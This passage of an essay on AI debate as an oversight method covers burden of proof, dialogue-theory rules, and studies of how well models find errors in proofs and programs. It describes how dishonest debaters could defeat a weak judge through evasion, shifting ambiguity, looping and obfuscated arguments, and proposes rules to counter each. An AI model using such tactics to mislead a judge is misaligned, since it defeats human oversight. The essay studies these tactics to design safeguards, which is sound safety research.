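In a commentary on van Laar and Krabbe, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal objected that not every critic can have a duty to help her adversary. In what he calls a dispute, each side aims to win. A critic who tells her adversary how to answer her works against her own goal, so it makes no sense to call such help her burden. Dascal would limit the duty to discussions whose rules impose it. He favours cooperative criticism, and quotes a 1695 letter in which Leibniz says he reads other people's work to improve himself, not to find their failures.

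AI debate is a dispute in Dascal's sense, because training rewards each debater for winning. An opponent will explain her doubts only if refusing would hurt her chances of winning more than explaining would, and the rules can ensure that it does. For example, the judge could ignore an unexplained challenge to a presumption and give each debater a fixed number of bare challenges for everything else. With five bare challenges instead of 31, the opponent could take up only 20 minutes of the proponent's time. An honest opponent would lose little if she used them on the claims she doubted most.

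Requiring an explanation for all but a few challenges wouldn't stop a language model from challenging whatever it likes, because it can invent a plausible worry about almost anything. But the judge could treat a challenge as settled once the proponent has answered the stated worry. An opponent who invented a worry would then waste her challenge. This rule would be hard on an opponent with a good hunch that she can't put into words, so it may be worth keeping a few bare challenges even in a debate with strict time limits.

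Explanations carry another risk when the proponent is dishonest. Van Laar and Krabbe want the opponent to help the proponent find an argument that will convince her, but in an AI debate the proponent only has to convince the judge. If the opponent tells him exactly what worries her, he can make up an answer to fit, and a weak judge may not notice. It would be safer to make him commit to the details before he hears her explanation.

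### Keeping track of an evaded point

Debaters can also evade a burden by changing the subject. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) starts from a simple set of rules that Hamblin called the Why-Because System with Questions. Two players take turns asserting, withdrawing or asking about statements, and the system keeps a list of what each has accepted. A player who is asked "Why A?" can reply only by asserting A, saying that he doesn't accept A, or giving a reason B together with the claim that if B is true, so is A.

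Hamblin's rule is looser than the usual burden of proof, since a player can satisfy it by asserting A without giving any reason. This makes some sense if the player hasn't yet said anything about A. But a judge shouldn't let a debater who has already asserted something answer "why?" by repeating it.

Walton's extension allows reasons that have exceptions. "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies" is a reasonable argument until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. Walton also gives the players a list of common knowledge, agreed at the start. Neither player has to prove anything on the list, and a stricter version of the system forbids them to question it. This would prevent many pointless challenges. If 12 of the 31 claims in the endless "why?" example were common knowledge, the proponent would need 76 minutes to support the other 19, instead of 124 minutes for all 31.

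Walton uses an argument about a garden rake to see how the system handles evasion. Alfred says that Bob stole the rake from Kathy, and Dana says that he didn't. When Dana asks for proof, Alfred says that Bob took the rake from Kathy's yard and that Mary saw him. Dana replies that Mary has lied in the past. Instead of defending Mary, Alfred tells Dana to prove that Bob didn't steal the rake. Dana answers that Bob has a bill of sale showing that he bought it.

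Under van Laar and Krabbe's rules, Alfred may ask his question because Dana has said that Bob is innocent, but he is wrong to ask it instead of answering about Mary. In Walton's system, all arguments stay on a map until the debate closes, when the judge applies the burden of proof that the players set at the start. The doubt about Mary therefore still counts against Alfred's evidence after he changes the subject.

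Walton concludes that demanding proof can backfire, because Alfred's demand let Dana produce the strongest argument in the debate. But Dana was partly lucky to have a bill of sale. If only one innocent person in ten could produce one, Alfred's tactic would leave the other nine without an answer. A judge who remembered that Alfred had made the accusation, and that his only witness was in doubt, would still reject the accusation in all ten cases.

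In an AI debate, the judge could build the list of common knowledge from whatever both debaters accept before they start. A weak judge would then not have to decide what is obvious. However, a debater with a poor case might refuse to accept anything, to use up its opponent's time. The judge could deal with this by asking the debater to explain each refusal.

### Rules that came out of trial debates

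Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues reached similar rules by running debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of a judge who knew less than they did. They chose judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions on a short test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. When they found a way for a dishonest debater to gain an advantage, they looked for a rule to stop it.

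| What the dishonest debater could do | The group's rule | Similar norm in dialogue theory |
|---|---|---|
| Give vague answers and steer away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims and objections, and continue with one of them | Defend a claim or withdraw it |
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | Debaters may argue about which answer the claims support | A critic may question the step from reasons to conclusion |
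| Use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later | The opponent may question a saved copy of the debater | Debaters must stand by what they have said |
| Return to the same question again and again | A debater pays to choose where the debate goes next | Don't keep asking one thing |

The rule about separate claims resembles Aristotle's advice to separate questions at the start. In each round, each debater lists claims and may object to the other's. The next round deals with only one claim and the objection to it, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater can't escape by changing the subject, because the rules determine what the next round is about.

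The group also changed what the debaters argue about. The judge now decides which debater has given the better answer to a question, rather than whether a claim is true, because a claim like "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false when there is no king. If one debater's question contains a bad assumption, the other can propose a different answer, much as the pump company did in its corrective answer to its critic.

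Splitting an argument into claims creates a problem when the claims mislead only in combination. Suppose a proponent says that the pump passed every test last year and that no hospital has complained this month. Both claims are true, so the opponent has no false claim to attack, but there were only two tests, and the company withdrew the pump from hospitals six weeks ago. Under the group's rule, she can take the debate to the separate question of which answer is better given everything said in that round, and explain there why these facts don't show that the pump is safe.

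Separate answers can also hide how two claims are related. Suppose a dishonest debater relies on claims A and B. The honest debater is sure that they can't both be true, but doesn't know which is false. If she gives each a probability of 50 per cent, a judge who multiplies them will conclude that there is a 25 per cent chance both are true. To avoid this, the group has debaters answer each of one side's questions assuming that side's earlier answers were right. She can then say that A has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that B has no chance if A is true. A judge who splits a loaded question should likewise account for how its parts are related.

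### Questioning a saved copy

A dishonest debater can use ambiguity to avoid being held to one meaning. Aristotle thought that there would be no fallacies of ambiguity if people never made two questions into one, and an ambiguous claim can raise a different question for each of its meanings. Suppose a proponent says that the pump is "reliable". When the opponent shows that it fails on battery power, he says that he meant reliable on mains power. If she had shown that it fails on mains power, he could have said that he meant battery power.

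The group's solution relies on copying the debaters, which is possible with AIs but not with people. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning. If the proponent has used six ambiguous words, each with two possible meanings, a copy that guesses has one chance in 64 of choosing the convenient meaning for all six.

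If the copy's answers are inconsistent, the opponent can quote them to the judge. Otherwise, the proponent has committed himself to details in which she can look for the flaw. Hamblin's system has a similar move, in which a player who has accepted both a statement and its denial is asked to say which he holds. Questioning the copy also reduces the risk that the opponent's explanations will help a dishonest proponent, because she can find out what he meant before he learns what worries her.

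This rule seems well suited to a weak judge, who may be able to see that two answers conflict without understanding the physics. It works less well if the copy can say it doesn't know. Sometimes that will be honest, but a debater that learned to say it about every awkward detail would be as hard to hold to a definite claim as before. The judge could treat a detail the copy can't explain as one the proponent hasn't supported.

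Since nobody can save a copy of a person, the group tried two substitutes. In one, if a debater's answer about an earlier statement surprised the opponent, the opponent could go back to the point where the disputed term first appeared and change her moves. This required some good faith, because debaters might otherwise have gone back repeatedly. In the other, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the questions, which gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant.

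### Paying to continue

When a randomly picked debater chose where the debate continued, a dishonest one could use each turn to return to the same question, so the debate never reached a claim simple enough for the judge to check. To address this looping, a new rule has both debaters say at the end of each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses where to go next. If both will, the system picks one of them at random to choose.

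Unlike the burden of criticism, a charge doesn't require the judge to decide whether a doubt is reasonable or whether it concerns a presumption. This helps when the judge knows little about the subject. But the charge also applies to honest debaters, so its size matters.

Suppose a win is worth 20 points and each choice deducts one. A dishonest debater who returns to the same question 30 times loses more than it could gain by winning. In the debate about prime numbers up to 100, Bob needs six splits to reach the false prime, so he loses at most six points. For a range up to a million he would need about twenty splits, and the deductions could use up everything he stood to win. The deduction therefore has to be small enough that an honest debater still gains from winning after the longest route the designer wants to allow. Bob also has the advantage of knowing which half of the range contains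 the mistake, while an opponent who didn't know would lose points on guesses.

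## Finding one wrong step in a long argument

Bob could narrow Alice's count down to the number 91 because he always knew which half contained the mistake, but most opponents have to search for it. Long arguments usually contain a mistake, because small risks of error add up. If an argument has 200 independent steps and each is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

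Suppose exactly one of n steps is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them. An opponent who checks them one at a time needs, on average,

(1 + 2 + … + n) / n = (n + 1) / 2 checks.

Someone checking a 200-step argument one step at a time needs 100.5 checks on average to find a single wrong step, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes per check. An argument with two wrong steps is easier to refute, because she needs to find only one of them, which takes 67 checks on average. If every step is right, she has to check all 200 to confirm it, which takes nearly 17 hours.

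The judge can't rely on a wrong step causing visible problems elsewhere in the argument. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one wrong assertion, the rest of a proof can be valid step by step and still prove nothing.

### Halving the search

The judge can search much faster if the argument is a chain of results, each calculated from the one before. Suppose a calculation has 1,024 steps, the starting figure is right and the final one is wrong. She checks the result after step 512. If it is wrong, there is a mistake in the first half, and if it is right, there is a mistake in the second half. Each check halves the range, so she finds a faulty step in ten checks, compared with about 512 on average if she checks the steps one at a time. This works even if there are several mistakes, because at least one step between a right result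 and a wrong one must be wrong.

The method requires the proponent to commit to his intermediate results. If he gives only the final figure, the opponent has no midpoint to check. If he can revise the midpoint after she objects, he can move the mistake into the other half.

She also has to know what the intermediate results should be. Bob could count primes, but an opponent of a mathematical proof may not know whether the statement in the middle is true. She can check whether step 512 follows from step 511, but that check covers only one step.

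Even if the judge knows all the right results, she will miss some mistakes. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which happens to be correct. Repeatedly halving the argument locates the step where the results change from true to false, so it can't find a bad step that leads to a true result.

The search also depends heavily on each check, because one wrong answer can send her into a half that contains no mistake. If she judges each midpoint correctly 95 per cent of the time, she has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten right.

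### Checkers who make mistakes

When halving isn't possible, the opponent has to judge each step directly, and she will sometimes object to a sound one. Suppose an argument has one flawed step in 200, and she flags flawed steps 70 per cent of the time and sound steps 2 per cent of the time. On average she will flag 0.7 flawed steps and 199 × 0.02 = 3.98 sound ones, so only about 15 per cent of the steps she flags will be flawed.

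At a false alarm rate of 2 per cent per step, a sound argument of 200 steps has less than a 2 per cent chance of passing without a flag. A judge who rejected every argument with a flagged step would therefore reject nearly all sound arguments of that length. For 90 per cent of them to pass, the checker could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 1,900.

Checking twice can help, depending on how the judge combines the answers. The figures below assume that the two checks make their mistakes independently.

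| When a step counts as flagged | Chance of catching the flaw | Sound steps flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 70% | 4.0 | 15% |
| Either of two checks flags it | 91% | 7.9 | 10% |
| Both checks flag it | 49% | 0.1 | 86% |

Requiring both checks to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses half the flaws. If the second check repeats the first one's mistakes, adding it makes no difference.

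### How well models find mistakes in proofs

Mathematical proofs are a good test of this skill because experts can usually agree on which step is wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for which three leading models of the time wrote proofs for 80 recent competition problems. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of these proofs. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper support or relied on an earlier mistake.

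The researchers then asked models to check the proofs. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on correct proofs and on flawed ones.

| Model | Is the whole proof sound? | Which step is the first wrong one? | First wrong step, after labelling every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 71% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 52% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 53% | 61% |

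All three models were better at telling whether a proof had a mistake than at saying where the mistake began. This is a problem for an opponent in a debate, who has to show the judge a specific mistake. Making the models label every step helped these three, probably because it forced them to look at each one, but it didn't help some weaker models. Thinking for longer also helped, while taking a majority vote among several quick judgements hardly did.

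Weaker models approved nearly every step, so they seldom rejected a good proof or caught a bad one. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. A smaller model accepted the step without comment. With such a judge, a proponent could meet the burden of proof by writing something that looked like a proof.

The checkers also found mistakes more easily in proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three authors, than in proofs by the other two. A judge's record of catching a weak debater's mistakes may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the judge will do against a strong one.

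These results are from 2025. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave the same proofs to Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models scored between 81 and 86 per cent at judging whether a whole proof was sound. These scores are slightly below GPT-5's, but the two groups prompted the models differently, so the gap doesn't show that models have become worse at checking.

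Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also built a test using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model wrote each step in ordinary prose and in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. The researchers counted the first step that failed in Lean for a mathematical reason as the first wrong step. The four newer models labelled every step correctly in 72 to 80 per cent of 200 such proofs.

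All four models got the same 26 proofs wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, there would probably have been one such proof or none. Some of the 26 may have wrong labels, since an audit suggested that Lean had rejected a fair number of sound steps because of their form. But the models probably share some weaknesses as well, so checking with a second model will help less than the table of double checks suggests.

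### Refuting by counterexample

An opponent can refute a claim that something always works by giving one case where it fails, without finding the wrong step in the argument. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it reaches a larger one. This works unless all the numbers are negative. For a list containing −3 and −1, the program returns 0 instead of −1. It's easy to see that this answer is wrong, but somebody has to think of trying negative numbers.

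In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find inputs that make faulty programs fail. They collected 324 faulty programs from programming contests and checked each proposed input automatically by comparing the faulty program's output with that of a correct program. The best models succeeded on less than 9 per cent of the programs, although their contest ratings suggested that they could solve nearly half of the same problems from scratch. Showing the strongest model, o3-mini, a correct solution raised its success rate only from 8.6 to 9.3 per cent.

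Sinha and colleagues mention Brandolini's law and worry that AI-written research could overwhelm the people who have to refute it. But they chose programs that were hard to break, removing those that random inputs could defeat and favouring those that had passed many tests before failing. The comparison with solving is also rough, because they estimated the solving rate from ratings. Their result shows that refuting a subtle mistake can be harder than avoiding it, but not how often this is true of ordinary mistakes.

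Later models with better tools succeeded much more often on a different set of programs. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) let models run the faulty program, calculate its limits and revise a failed attack. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65 per cent of the programs and GPT-5-Mini 51 per cent. When DeepSeek had to answer without reasoning first, its success rate fell to 24 per cent. Shi and colleagues still say that breaking a program is often no easier than solving the original problem.

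The early results may have been poor partly because developers had mostly trained models to prove things. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found an easy way to make practice material for disproving, by taking a theorem with a known proof and dropping one of its conditions. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without the condition "greater than 2" the claim is false, because 2 is a counterexample. Any counterexample must break the removed condition, so a model can get partial credit for finding a case that breaks it.

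This method produced about 575,000 candidate problems, though some may have no counterexample because the dropped condition wasn't needed. The trained model had to find a counterexample and prove in Lean that it worked. On a test of 1,058 problems, it solved 222 at the first attempt, while the best existing model solved 127. On two other tests, it solved 47 and 56 per cent more than the best competing model. It still failed on nearly four-fifths of the main test, though some failures may have come from faulty translations of the problems into Lean.

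### When checking is easier than producing

These results seem to conflict with the common view in AI research that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that producing an answer means searching through many possibilities and checking one doesn't. Anyone who can check answers can in principle produce them by trying possibilities until one passes, so the difference between the two tasks is the computation that search takes. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether there is always a way to avoid the search.

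*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes checking an argument as easier than writing one, because the writer has to discover a series of deductions that leads to the conclusion, while the checker only has to see whether each given step holds. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to memory, since picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it.

Pandit and colleagues found some support for this view. On all but a few problems, the three models judged a larger share of the steps in their own proofs correctly than they had written correctly. This is a fairly low bar, because a checker that approved every step would score the same on both measures, and a model only had to reject more wrong steps than correct ones to do better.

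Being good at solving problems doesn't guarantee being good at finding wrong steps. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model to solve mathematics problems, its success rate rose from 30 to 47.5 per cent, but it became no better at labelling steps on their test. Still, the better checkers in Pandit and colleagues' study tended to be better at mathematics, so a checker may need some ability to solve the problems.

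The conflict mostly disappears once one asks what the checker has to search for.

| Task | What the checker has to find | What is usually easier |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a counterexample that somebody has proposed | Nothing | Checking |
| Checking a proof with every step written out | Nothing, but she has to read it all | Checking |
| Checking a proof that leaves out steps | The missing reasoning | It depends on the size of the gaps |
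| Breaking a program that nearly always works | An input that makes it fail | Sometimes producing a correct program |

In a debate, the opponent searches for the wrong step and the judge only has to test what she finds. Refutation can therefore take a lot of work for the opponent but little for the judge. The judge in the example doesn't need to understand the program to see that 0 is not on the list.

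The judge's task is harder if they have to write the standard that answers must meet. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models asked to list all the acceptable answers to a question leave some out without noticing. Writing such a list requires a search, so a judge who needs one could let both debaters propose additions before the debate starts.

### Checking one step at a time

If long proofs are hard to check because the reader has to keep so much in mind, it should help to check small pieces separately. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tests this on 21 AI-written proofs of research problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The checker had to expand each step into a more detailed argument and say whether each supporting claim came from the proof itself, outside sources or routine background knowledge.

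Every step begins as "open". It becomes "verified" only when the checker has supported everything it relies on, and "flawed" only when the checker can point to something specific, such as a false statement or a misused theorem. The checker must then re-examine the alleged flaw before it counts. If no step makes progress in five successive attempts, the proof fails even though nobody has found anything false in it. The author therefore bears the burden of proof, but a step isn't treated as wrong just because it hasn't been shown to be right.

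The system rejected all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones, so its three errors were all rejections of valid proofs. When models read each proof as a whole, they accepted about two of the invalid ones. Checking one sentence at a time without the system's stricter rules also produced three errors, but it accepted one invalid proof and rejected two valid ones.

The three valid proofs that failed the check all relied on unstated conventions. The checker accepted one of them after Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's original conditions. Strict checking may therefore penalize an honest expert who leaves out what every colleague knows. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked only to find flaws or gaps, but suspects that its training data included discussions of these proofs.

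The system in *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks each step of a proof into smaller moves and writes down what each suspicious move has to establish. It then translates that claim into Lean and tries to prove or disprove it. If the search for a proof fails or runs out of time, the result counts as inconclusive, since a failed search may only mean that the prover wasn't good enough.

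Such a system can easily check the wrong thing. Suppose a proof goes from A to B and from B to C. A powerful prover might show directly that A implies C, and so miss a mistake about B. The translation can also change the claim, for example by adding a condition that makes it true. Wang and colleagues therefore test whether the Lean version means the same as the original before they trust the result. As a similar precaution, *ProofGap* (2026) ties each formal check to one identifiable step of the original proof.

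On 350 competition problems, GPT-5.4 correctly identified the first wrong step, or recognised that the proof was sound, 72 per cent of the time when it read the proof directly and 81 per cent with the full system. On 200 university problems, the system raised its accuracy from 75 to 84.5 per cent. When Wang and colleagues removed the division into smaller moves, accuracy on the competition problems fell to 61 per cent, lower than with no system. Without the test of meaning, it fell to 71 per cent.

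The small model Qwen3.5-9B improved even more, from 54 to 74 per cent on the competition problems, which put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 reading directly. It kept most of this gain when it used only the smaller moves, without Lean. This is encouraging for a weak judge, but the proofs were written by GPT-4o, a much older model, and a current model's mistakes may be harder to find.

### Making the proponent do the dividing

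In these systems the checker takes the argument apart. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that would let the author do this instead. The proof consists of modules written in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the reasoning that connects them, and names the other modules it relies on. No module may rely on itself, even through a chain of others.

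A checker takes one module at a time and checks whether its conclusion follows from its premises, assuming that the modules it relies on are right, since those get their own checks. If the modules are short and each relies on only a few others, the amount the checker has to read at once doesn't grow with the length of the proof. This matters because language models tend to perform worse on longer texts.

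One of their examples comes from a competition problem about a set of numbers, S. An early part of the proof shows that S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later part wrongly takes this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. But 1 and −2 have different signs, and neither is the negative of the other. The two statements look alike and are far apart in a long proof, but in the module the earlier result appears as a premise right beside the reasoning that misuses it.

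The format gives the work of recording dependencies to the proponent, who can do it fastest. Suppose each of 200 steps relies on two earlier statements. An opponent who needs a minute to track down each one will spend 400 minutes working out what depends on what. The proponent already knows, so if he needs ten seconds to write down each reference, he will spend about 67 minutes. He also has to do it only once, however many people check the argument.

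Modules can shorten the search as well. Suppose he divides the 200 steps into 20 modules of ten steps. If the opponent can tell within a minute whether a module's conclusion is true, she can read the conclusions in order until she reaches the first false one, then check the steps in that module. With one wrong step, this takes 38 minutes on average instead of more than eight hours. If she can't recognise a false conclusion, she still has to search step by step, but once she finds the flaw, the judge has to read only the ten steps in that module.

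Barkallah and colleagues tested the format by having a model rewrite existing proofs as modules and then check them. They compared this with the same model reading the original proofs.

| Proofs | Reading the original | Checking modules |
|---|---|---|
| 200 competition proofs from Hard2Verify | Caught about 90% of wrong steps in eight runs | Caught about as many, with 28% fewer false alarms per proof |
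| 100 research papers with 109 known errors | Missed roughly 40% of the errors in eight runs | Also missed roughly 40%, but caught more than reading the original did |
| 16 research proofs by AI systems, with 24 errors | Caught 54% of the errors in one run | Caught 66%, with about the same share of false alarms |

In the eight-run tests, an error counted as found if any run reported it, which catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Some of the apparent false alarms in the research papers may have been real errors that the authors had never reported. The gain on the 16 AI-written proofs was about three more errors found, so it could easily be larger or smaller in another sample.

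The checker's side did all the rewriting in these tests, so they show that modules make mistakes easier to find but don't measure how much work the format adds for an author. Barkallah and colleagues expect writing in modules to take little extra work compared with finding the proof. That seems likely for an honest author who knows how his argument works. An author who isn't sure why one step follows from another will find it much harder, but the judge would want to know about that uncertainty.

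A debate could therefore require the proponent to submit his argument in modules. If a module's conclusion doesn't follow from its stated premises, he would have to add the missing premise or lose the point. Under this rule, the three valid proofs that failed in Sun's study might also have passed, because the AI systems that wrote them could have stated their conventions as premises. The opponent could then challenge a convention directly if she thought it didn't apply.

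A dishonest proponent might put his whole argument into one module, so the rules need to limit the length of a module. He might also hide a false claim among the premises, where a checker who only asks what follows from them won't notice it. To prevent this, the judge could require a separate list of every premise that no module proves, and invite the opponent to challenge those first.

So far the evidence comes from mathematics, where premises can guarantee a conclusion. Barkallah and colleagues expect the same approach to work in the empirical sciences, but a module in those fields usually makes its conclusion only probable. Small doubts can therefore still add up across modules, even if a checker finds no mistake in any of them.

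## When an argument is wrong but nobody can say where

A debater needs time to find one wrong step in an opponent's long argument. In the original 2018 proposal for AI debate, Irving and colleagues assumed that she would have as much time as she wanted. They based the proposal on a theorem from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

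The theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. If an AI system gives the program evidence to check, the program can decide the problems in the class NP. For example, a judge who couldn't find the factors of 8,051 could easily check that 83 × 97 is the right answer.

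Adding a second AI system lets the judge decide harder problems. The first system has to find a statement that survives every reply the second could make, and each further turn adds another layer of replies. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves and counting the primes in an enormous range.

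The judge has to read very little. If a debate lasts 40 turns, with ten possible statements at each turn, there are 10⁴⁰ possible debates, and the judge reads one of them. That is enough if both sides play perfectly, because the debater with the right answer can then win whatever the opponent says. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge doesn't need to read the whole transcript. The number of places where the judge has to look grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a few more.

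But to play perfectly, a debater may have to work through all 10⁴⁰ debates, and the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power to do so. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They hoped that a trained model would have shortcuts through an argument too long to write out, and that debate would let it show the judge the parts that mattered.

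### The physics debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how they began to test this at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 by running debates between people about physics problems. The debaters were researchers and contractors. In each debate, one honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means that might work.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team looked for puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. The aim was for judges to answer correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.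 The early free-form debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

New rules reduced evasion and ambiguity, but they didn't help with a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Ignoring friction, the two jets had to reach equally far, or else someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued that one jet would go farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but still couldn't find the mistake in it.

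The team wanted each verdict to depend on one small claim, because comparing the overall strength of two large arguments is hard for a judge who doesn't understand the subject. In this case, a judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing, but nobody knew which small claim to pick.

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could use arguments like this on every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of questions in which the dishonest answers to the lower questions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the question above them. There seemed to be no easy way to find the mistake without reading every question in the tree, because at the early forks either branch could have contained it.

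The honest arguments were no tidier than the dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest trees, and one already had around 30 questions with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' final probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, which is what one would expect if a doubter thinks there is one mistake but doesn't know where. If exactly one of 25 final claims is false, she should give each a probability of 96 per cent.

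The judge learns almost nothing by checking one of those claims. Suppose sound and flawed arguments are equally common, and the judge picks one of the 25 claims at random and finds it is true. The chance that the argument contains a mistake falls only from 50 to 49 per cent.

There is little evidence that debaters can do this in general. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written and reviewed a number of these arguments but had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and infer that debaters in some settings are likely to end up using it. This is worrying because nobody had set out to produce the problem, and training rewards whatever wins. But a few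 physics puzzles can't show how often it would happen elsewhere.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano describe an obfuscated argument as one with so many steps that random checks are unlikely to find the few wrong ones that make it invalid. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

An investigation of the leaked memo could run into the same difficulty. Suppose a newspaper prints extracts from the memo, so the opponent knows that one of the two hundred people in the office leaked it. The proponent claims that nobody on the first floor leaked it and that nobody on the second floor did. One of those claims must be false, but the opponent can't tell which from the extracts. If the proponent then divides each floor into teams and each team into desks, she has to guess each time which claim is false.

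Brown-Cohen and colleagues worry about cases where the dishonest debater needs only a modest amount of computation, but the honest one has to solve a problem that no practical amount of computation can solve. This is the most extreme form of the refutation asymmetry, because giving the honest debater ten or a hundred times as long would make no difference.

Barnes and Christiano looked for a sign that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but two possible signs also appear in many honest arguments. One is that the argument differs from the debater's real reasons for its belief. An honest expert often relies on intuitions and shortcuts that a layperson can't check, and has to build a different argument for the judge. The other is that the argument is long and depends on every step being right.

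### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. No published method can find those primes in a practical amount of time, but a computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime.

A smaller number shows how this is possible. If p is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 can't be prime. The calculation proves that 91 has smaller factors without revealing that they are 7 and 13. Computers use more refined tests for large numbers, but these can also show that factors exist without finding them.

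Suppose Bob says that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself, and Alice says that it has none. Bob runs a test, which reports that the number isn't prime. He then defends the test in two steps:

1. A certain mathematical lemma is true.
2. The lemma implies that the test is always right when it says that a number isn't prime.

Alice picks some number X and also gives an argument in two steps:

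1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, apart from possibly itself.

Bob knows that at least one of Alice's steps is false, because his test shows that the number has factors. If the number were 91 and X were 5, her second step would be the false one. But for RSA-2048 he can't tell which step is false. If he could reliably tell for any X that Alice chose, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, which nobody knows how to do.

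So Bob says, "One of your two steps is false, but I can't say which." This is true, and he has a good reason for saying it. Alice can say the same about his argument. Her claim would be false, but a judge who doesn't understand the lemma can't tell that from what she says.

Examining the arguments more closely doesn't help much. The smaller factor can't be greater than the square root of RSA-2048, a 309-digit number, so halving the range until one number is left takes about 1,024 splits. Bob didn't have to guess when Alice miscounted the primes up to 100. If he has to guess which half contains the factor at every split here, his chance of ending at the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁸. The debate will almost certainly end at a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048, and the judge will correctly find that Alice's last claim is true.

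| | Bob's sound argument | Alice's false argument |
|---|---|---|
| What its author says | Every step is very likely to be right | Every step is very likely to be right |
| What the other debater says | There is a mistake somewhere | There is a mistake somewhere |
| What the judge finds by checking one small step | It is right | It is almost always right |
| What the judge would find by checking everything | No mistake | At least one mistake |

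Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat a debate. As Barnes explained to Filan, the proof that a primality test works isn't very long, and finding a mistake in it would be much easier than finding the factors. Bob may be able to convince the judge of this. If an opponent would find an existing mistake in the proof 95 per cent of the time, her failure to find one lowers the chance of a mistake from 50 to about 5 per cent, whereas Alice's failure to find a factor barely changes the chance that one exists.

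They therefore expect that the rules could ban arguments like Alice's. They worry more about the physics arguments, whose honest and dishonest versions looked alike. They also point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years, so failing to find a mistake isn't always reassuring, even in mathematics.

### Who wins by default

If neither debater can point to a mistake, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. The rules Barnes and colleagues used in 2019 treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. The alternative is to let the opponent win whenever the judge still has doubts.

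Suppose a judge hears 200 debates. In 100 of them, the argument is short enough that the opponent can find any flaw and the judge can confirm there are no others. In the other 100, the argument is too long for anyone to search. Half the arguments in each group are sound, and a claim is true only when its argument is sound.

| Rule for arguments in which nobody has shown a flaw | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
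|---|---|---|
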